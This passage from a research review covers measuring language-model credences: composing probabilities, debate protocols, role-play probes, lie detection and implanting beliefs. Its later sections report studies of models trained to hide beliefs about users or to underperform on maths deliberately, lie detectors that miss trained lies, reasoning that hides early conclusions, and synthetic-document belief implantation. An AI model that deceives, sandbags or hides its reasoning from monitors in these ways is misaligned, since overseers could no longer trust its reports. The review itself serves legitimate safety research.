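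King and colleagues used only text because many agents run on commercial models whose internals are hidden. With an open model, one could present each leaf claim with its evidence and read the model's activations at the end of the claim. The later steps would stay the same.

### Networks of factors

Many conclusions don't depend on a list of necessary claims. Whether magnesium will help a particular patient depends on considerations that each make it somewhat more or less likely. *BIRD* (2024) has a language model list such factors, each with a set of mutually exclusive values, and then averages over the possible combinations f:

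P(outcome | context) = Σ P(outcome | f) × Πⱼ P(fⱼ | context)

BIRD takes only coarse judgements from the language model and adjusts the probabilities in an explicit Bayesian network to fit them. In the original tests, this method beat the model's own probabilities by 30%.

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found that BIRD often lists too few factors. About 12% of the contexts in their test matched none of them, so BIRD returned "unknown". ANCHOR generates many more factors and groups them by theme, but a longer list contains more overlap. A naive Bayes model treats all the factors as independent once the outcome is fixed. With two equally likely outcomes, it gives:

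P(O₁ | factors) = Π P(f | O₁) / [Π P(f | O₁) + Π P(f | O₂)]

Suppose O₁ is the claim that magnesium helps, and two factors are "low magnesium on a blood test" and "a diet short of magnesium". If each factor has a probability of 0.7 under O₁ and 0.3 under O₂, naive Bayes gives O₁ a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. But both factors mostly indicate the same thing, a magnesium deficiency.

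ANCHOR therefore builds a second network with hidden variables between the outcome and the factors. Suppose the hidden variable is deficiency, which has a probability of 0.8 under O₁ and 0.2 under O₂, and each factor has a probability of 0.7 with a deficiency and 0.3 without one. Observing two factors then gives O₁ a probability of 0.41/(0.41 + 0.17), or about 0.71. More signs of deficiency could not raise this probability above 0.8. ANCHOR's verdict is a weighted average of the two networks' results.

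The main test gave a model two details that favoured the same outcome and checked whether its probabilities correctly showed which detail favoured it more, or that both favoured it equally. With Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR had an average F1 of 0.606. BIRD scored 0.526 after Qiu and colleagues forced it to match at least one factor. Probabilities that the model stated directly scored 0.470, those from its output tokens 0.447, and random guessing 0.333. The test depends on the order of the probabilities, so it does not show that they are calibrated.

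ANCHOR prompts the language model for the probability of the outcome given each factor, and a conditional probability read from the model's activations could replace that answer. The quality of these probabilities matters, since F1 fell by 0.11 to 0.14 when Qiu and colleagues replaced the model's answers with frequency-based estimates.

Overlap is also a problem when several models judge the same claim. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) combines the confidence of two models after a debate. If both models give the same answer with confidence 0.8, treating them as independent gives 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. Assuming independence made the combined system overconfident, because the models had partly repeated each other's evidence. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount w, fitted to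 labelled answers. With w = 0.5, the combined confidence in this example is 0.8, the same as for one model alone. The discount improved calibration without changing the ranking of answers. Two probes that read the same activations would presumably need a large discount too.

### Supporting and attacking arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) arranges a model's reasons as a debate about a claim. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested a version in which the language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then one for and one against each of those. The model also gives a base score to each of the six arguments and to the claim.

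A fixed rule then works from the outermost arguments inwards. One such rule, DF-QuAD, takes a base score v, the strength s of the support and the strength a of the attack, and gives:

- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the support is stronger
- v − v(a − s) otherwise

Suppose the claim that magnesium reduces attacks has a base score of 0.5, a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an attacking argument of strength 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If a reply of strength 0.5 then attacks the attacking argument, that argument's strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

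Later systems keep this structure. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models and labels a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) starts every claim at a neutral 0.5 and allows "uncertain" as a verdict. In all of them, a credence read from a model's internal representations would most naturally serve as the base score of each argument.

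The rule lets a person who disagrees with a verdict find the argument responsible and change its score. But the rule doesn't come from probability theory, so the final strength is a credence only by stipulation. Freedman and Toni tested whether the strengths behave like credences. They had GPT-4o generate claims with uncertain truth values, along with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and then checked the results by hand. Averaged over seven models, the strengths of a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 71% of cases. The figure was 72% when they asked the models for a probability directly. The more specific claim correctly got the lower number 58% of the time with either method.

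The models are old by now (the strongest was GPT-4o), and Freedman and Toni averaged five direct answers but had the resources for only one set of arguments per claim. Still, the errors with negation must come from the model writing different arguments for the negation or scoring them differently, not from DF-QuAD. If the same arguments switched sides, and the base scores of the claim and its negation added up to 1, the final strengths would too.

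### Prover-estimator debate

The systems described so far assume that nobody designed the argument to mislead. A dishonest model could hide one false step among a hundred plausible ones, and an honest opponent might be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proposes a training game for this situation.

One model, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and it gains in proportion to how wrong the probability was in that direction. This repeats for several rounds on smaller subclaims.

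The estimator can defeat a flawed argument without finding the false step. If one of a hundred subclaims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 0.99. The prover can't gain on average by challenging these probabilities, because 99% of the subclaims are true. But if the subclaims are treated as independent, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the argument fails. The proof makes this precise by requiring the estimator's probabilities to give nearly the same average result as the true answers on the tests available to the prover.

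The guarantee assumes the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities barely change the verdict. The hundred-step argument is unstable, since raising each probability from 0.99 to 1 would raise the joint probability from 0.37 to 1. Adams and Levine's telephone survey is closer to what the prover needs, because the conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats would still hold if many of the answers were wrong. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, an honest prover may be unable to win. The guarantee also assumes the judge can answer the smallest questions correctly.

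Measuring the estimator's credences from its internal representations could provide a check on the probabilities it reports. The game rewards the estimator for reporting probabilities that the prover can't exploit, and these may differ from its credences if it has learned what the prover tends to miss.

### Composed and direct verdicts

All these systems produce a composed verdict, which one can compare with the model's direct verdict on the conclusion. *Latent Coherence*, published in October 2026, made this comparison with seven frontier models on problems where the right probability is known. The test uses the law of total probability:

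P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

In one problem, X is the claim that a textile plant will close. Three sources have reported on it, and the records show how reliable each has been. The unknown z is whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless, and the plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The composed answer is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Models were asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

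The table gives gaps and errors in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between verdicts | Error, direct | Error, composed | Composed closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
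| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |

Composing the answer usually didn't make it more accurate, and longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The gaps were almost zero for plain calculations and largest when X was a conjunction of several claims and the evidence was verbal, reaching 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The arguments people want to check are usually more like these harder problems.

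King and colleagues got a much better result from composition. On 495 development runs, they showed the model its own graph of claims and evidence and asked for an overall probability, which gave a calibration error of 0.35. Multiplying the leaf probabilities instead gave 0.10. Composition probably did better here than in the other test because the direct estimates in the agent tests were far too high, and multiplying lowered them. The frontier models in the other test had no such large bias. Composition didn't give the best ranking of agent runs, however. The product had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 when the model was only instructed to think in terms of such a graph and gave one number.

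### When a gap between the verdicts is informative

In every model that *Latent Coherence* tested, larger gaps between the two verdicts went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the two errors. If the verdicts differ by 0.6, at least one must be wrong by 0.3 or more. Measuring the gap doesn't require labels, so it is an easy way to find answers that need checking. A small gap doesn't guarantee that either verdict is accurate, because both can make the same mistake.

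Which verdict to trust depends on the model. Among answers with gaps above 0.5, the composed verdict was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but 28% for Haiku and 38% for DeepSeek. Researchers would have to check this on problems with known answers for each model, and probably for each probe.

Some gaps come only from wording. *Latent Coherence* asked some questions in three ways and separated the variation between wordings from the incoherence that remained. If r̄ is a problem's average gap over the three wordings, with its sign, and σ² is the variance between wordings, the persistent part is:

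persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

GLM and Gemini had the same average gap and similar variation between wordings, but GLM's persistent gap was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave most of Gemini's. Rewording typically changed the gap by about 0.5 for both models, so a gap of 0.3 from a single wording is weak evidence.

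The two verdicts must also be about the same proposition. An ARES score measures how well an argument supports its conclusion, so a low score alongside a high direct credence may only mean that the model believes the conclusion for other reasons. The comparison also depends on assumptions about how the premises are related. In the migraine argument, different assumptions give composed credences anywhere from 0.605 to 0.71, so a direct reading of 0.70 would not indicate an error.

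Finally, a gap may come from splitting up the argument incorrectly. In one of King and colleagues' cases, an agent entered a forbidden value, the system rejected it, and the agent corrected it and finished the task. The graph included the violation but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed policy got 0.10. This lowered the verdict to 0.08, although the agent had succeeded. A person who checked the cited step could have found the correction and overruled the verdict.

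## Readings under role-play, lying and implanted beliefs

Suppose a user asks a model to play a supplement salesperson, and the character tells a customer that oral magnesium reduces migraine attacks. A probe reading of 0.9 for that claim has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a high credence in the claim, the activations may represent what the salesperson would believe, or the probe may have detected that the model is about to write "yes". These three usually agree on ordinary factual questions, so a probe trained on such questions could track any of them. They can differ when the model role-plays or lies, so those cases help test which one the probe tracks. Training a model on invented facts is another test, because researchers choose what the model is supposed to believe.

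### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model it was "opposite day" and added two example questions with reversed answers. The probe then scored wrong answers above right ones. It had apparently learned to track the answer expected in the conversation, which is the true answer only when the conversation is normal.

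Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day examples labelled by their actual truth, but other conversations still reversed its readings. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. During this conversation, readings reversed for questions about its topic but stayed about the same for basic science questions. The researchers had inserted a finished script as if the conversation had taken place, and Gemma had written none of it. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. In a script where two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth.

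These reversals might mean that the model's own credences changed over a long conversation, or that it was representing what its character would say while its own credences stayed the same. In either case, a probe that works at the start of a conversation may give misleading readings later, and stable readings for basic science would not reveal the problem. Questions about machine consciousness also lack agreed answers, which is why the researchers included the chakra conversation.

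### Do models believe what their characters say?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tried to separate a model's view from that of the character it plays. The study used 15 characters, including Darwin and Aristotle, with two groups of false statements for each. The first group contained statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The second contained statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a probe that tracks only truth should treat the two groups alike.

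They induced the characters with a system prompt describing the character, or with a series of biographical questions and answers that suggested the character without naming it. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer the character's answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful data on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

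They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also tested behaviour by putting a false claim in the model's mouth and replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate test checked whether the model would reason from the claim in a later question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in reading | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
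|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model fully adopted the characters' identities, but its readings hardly changed. Readings for falsehoods the characters would have believed averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the characters' time and are still true. Most of that 0.43 predated the training, presumably because the statements sound plausible. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character. It stood by true statements 65% of the time, so it was not just giving in to every challenge.

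Role-play had a small, consistent effect. For all 15 characters, both a system prompt and training on answers in character shifted readings towards falsehoods the character would have believed, relative to those it would have rejected. The readings also predicted to some extent whether models would stand by a claim. Models stood by about 7% of claims with readings one standard deviation below average and 27% of those with readings one standard deviation above.

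The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct, because its rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whereas the character results are for outdated beliefs about the world. The more intensive training methods also rotated the truth direction. The average cosine between the directions before and after Open Character Training was only 0.40. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. The original probe gave at least as large a rise for emergent misalignment, which supports that result. For Open Character Training, only the retrained probe gave lower readings for modern truths that the characters would have rejected.

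Sturgeon and colleagues show that a model's answers can change greatly while its truth readings barely change. They interpret this as the model playing a character without adopting the character's beliefs. But they measured the readings without altering them, so their results do not establish whether the model uses the truth direction when it answers. If it does not, a stable reading is only weak evidence that the model's beliefs stayed the same.

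### Ablation and steering

Besides steering, researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by ablation, which removes whatever the activation contains along it. If d is a truth direction of length 1:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h·d)d

Suppose the activation h is (3, 1) and the direction d is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of this vector with d is 0, so a probe that reads along d now gives the same output for every statement. The rest of the activation is unchanged. If ablation doesn't change the model's answers, they probably did not depend on that direction.

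Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment made a model label false statements as true. This shows that the direction can change the model's answers, but not that it normally determines them. Ablation tests that by removing the direction and checking whether the answers change.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) used ablation to study role-play. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500. They endorsed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% out of character. The truth readings for these statements also shifted towards "true", which might suggest that the role changed the models' beliefs and the new beliefs changed their answers.

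But removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model endorsed 5% of the falsehoods out of character and 65% in character, a 13% reduction in that 60-point effect would still leave it endorsing about 57% in character. Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning had induced the character.

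Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. Ablating a few directions can miss information that the model also stores elsewhere or non-linearly, so its answers might still depend on a representation of truth that the probes did not find. If the same ablation disrupts the model's answers out of character, the role bypasses a direction the model normally relies on. If not, the model may never have used that direction, and the probe would fail the use standard in both settings.

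The two studies are compatible, though Sturgeon and colleagues emphasise how little the readings moved and Ghosh emphasises that they moved at all. If in-character answers mostly bypass the truth directions, a model can answer as a scholar of 1500 with only a small change in its readings. The readings would then be a poor guide to what the model will say in character. They may still reflect what it would say out of character, but neither study establishes this.

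A direction that passes a causal test in one setting may not work the same way in another. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness differ between the personas a model adopts. A researcher who wants to read credences during role-play would therefore need to repeat the steering and ablation tests in that role.

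The default assistant may itself be a role the model plays. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on documents claiming that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". Afterwards, it acted as though it believed X when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers who study lie detection usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. To test a detector, they need models whose beliefs they already know. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex, so the training does not guarantee that the claim is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models with trained-in hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that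 most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type acts on a hidden belief that the user is female. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". When the user asks about their gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and answers that it has no information. Another type deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

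They verified the beliefs mainly by reading this reasoning, and discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly express the belief. Since the training data had included such reasoning, they also checked whether the beliefs affected new kinds of task. Among the models with a belief about gender, those based on Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of new cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

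A separate test covered lies that a prompt had asked for. It used 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model is lying.
- A deception probe, trained on facts paired with prompts to be honest or deceptive, averages its scores over the tokens of the answer.
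- A follow-up probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" after someone asks whether it lied.
- A log-probability classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each.

All four did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. The three that do not read the reasoning did much worse on models trained to lie. The table gives median scores for the same underlying models in both settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

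| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The deception probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so much of its failure came from the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set each cut-off to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests. If 1% of honest answers in the new test had also exceeded the probe's cut-off, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only 5% of the lies.

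The type of lie seems to explain some of the drop, since concealing a belief about the user is different from answering a trivia question wrongly. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to keep the user's gender secret, the deception probe and the log-probability classifier were already near chance. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline.

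The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, but the verification method favoured it. Lies stayed in the test only if the model's reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which is the same evidence the judge needs to catch them. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the hidden belief in 60 of them. The researchers discard the other 40 because they cannot verify the belief. If the judge catches 54 of the remaining 60, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its rate on all 100 would be only 54% if it missed every discarded lie. The models also had no training or instruction to hide their beliefs from someone reading the reasoning.

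This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting the lie. A verified test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, but they consider current methods far too unreliable to support a claim such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has goal G".

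The detectors look for signs of lying, whereas a credence reading is about a particular claim. A more direct test would apply a truth probe to "The user is female" and compare the reading with the model's denial. The study does not report such a test, so we don't know whether a truth probe would recover the hidden belief. The results do suggest that a probe validated on lies a model was prompted to tell may not work on lies it was trained to tell.

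### Conclusions reached before the reasoning ends

The judge also can't succeed unless the written reasoning shows what the model has concluded. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the written reasoning matches the model's conclusion in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the models' reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer to a multiple-choice question in three ways: a probe used the activations up to that point, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and another language model read the text and reported any answer it indicated.

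Their probe takes a weighted average of the activations h₁, h₂, … at all the tokens so far:

pooled activation = Σₜ aₜhₜ

The probe learns the weights aₜ, which add up to 1, during training. A second step turns the pooled activation into a probability for each option. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* found that single-token probes on Gemma-3 27B also stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of reasoning that averaged 260 tokens, and suggested that the model might compute the answer only at the end. The success of the pooled probe suggests another explanation, that the information was spread over several tokens, although the models and questions also differed.

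On MMLU, where many questions require only recall, the pooled probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader of the text could not do so until later. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1's probe assigned over 90% confidence to the eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

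On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the text reader improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the two still differed noticeably, though less than on MMLU. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better guide to a model's conclusions when the model needs that reasoning to find the answer.

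The probe's training labels were the model's own final answers. This avoids imposing the researchers' view of what is true, but the probe therefore predicts what the model will say. An early reading of 0.9 for option B could be a credence that B is correct, or a first guess that the model usually keeps. The word "performative" also goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since someone who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly check it.

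Expressions of doubt in the text were somewhat related to the readings. For 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout the response. In these responses, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither changes in the readings nor changes of mind in the text consistently came first. The result varied with the model, the dataset and the number of steps they allowed between the two.

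The probe was well calibrated on both sets of questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's performance. The readings are useful for deciding when to stop the model, whether or not they are credences.

### Facts implanted by training

Another way to test a reading is to give a model a belief and check whether the reading changes accordingly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, not 350°F. Their most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the claim were true. They compared it with a persuasive prompt and a method that edits selected weights.

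Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs that the model believed a claim: it applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, it maintained the claim under challenge, and its activations resembled those for ordinary facts. Editing selected weights generally failed to produce beliefs that carried over to related tasks. The prompt and the documents both succeeded at this, but the prompted beliefs often collapsed when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed. The beliefs from documents mostly remained, except for egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

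They then trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. An implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false. Both the prompt and the documents had high success rates, except for the most egregious claims. The probe therefore gave similar results whether or not the belief survived a challenge. This fits the earlier evidence that a premise in the prompt can strongly affect readings.

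A stricter test used an adversarial probe, which is trained to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

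If no direction separates an implanted claim from ordinary facts, the model represents them very similarly, at least at the layer tested. But the model may still believe a claim that a probe can separate from ordinary facts, because the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents used to implant it. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, for example. Including implanted true facts helped to control for such differences but could not remove them all.

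Some implanted beliefs also depended on the task. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A single reading would not capture this difference, and neither "believes" nor "disbelieves" describes the model well.

Implanting one belief can also disturb others. Researchers tend to train models on synthetic documents after post-training, the further training that usually turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training at this stage made models treat unrelated invented things as real, which they call reality drift. Afterward, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

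Their alternative, published in October 2026, is grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record the resulting change in its weights, and add that change to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + (θ_base after documents − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The change can be added to later versions of the assistant without repeating the training. Nutter and colleagues measured belief in two ways. One compared the output probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after a question about whether something exists. The other applied a truth probe to statements that it exists. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents:

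| | Original assistant | Documents applied to assistant | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability that the documents' invented entities are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Output gap between real things and unrelated made-up ones | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Probe gap between real things and unrelated made-up ones | 30 points | 10 points | 19 points |

Grafting implanted the new beliefs at least as strongly as ordinary document training and did much less damage to the distinction between real and made-up things. In the same model, the credence that Harry Potter is real rose to 25% with grafting, compared with 55% with document training. On five false facts from an earlier study, grafting was slightly weaker, with a belief rate of 82% compared with 93% for document training, but it again caused far less drift.

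In its outputs, the model came to treat made-up things as real, but the main change in the probe readings was that real things scored lower. Their score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 after ordinary document training and to 0.67 after grafting, while the score for made-up things rose only from 0.45 to 0.50 and 0.48 respectively. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to the model's credences. Before either intervention, the probe already gave made-up things an average of 0.45, much as a two-class probe might for any unfamiliar name.

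Grafting only approximates including the documents before post-training. When Nutter and colleagues included them before a smaller post-training run of their own, the model believed in the target entities with almost no reality drift. In the same setup, grafting avoided only about a third of the drift on made-up things that training the finished assistant caused. On Llama 3.3 70B, grafting lowered the score for the behaviours the documents were meant to produce from 75 to 43 out of 100, although belief in the invented entities was slightly stronger. A model can apparently learn the facts in a set of documents without acting on them to the same degree.
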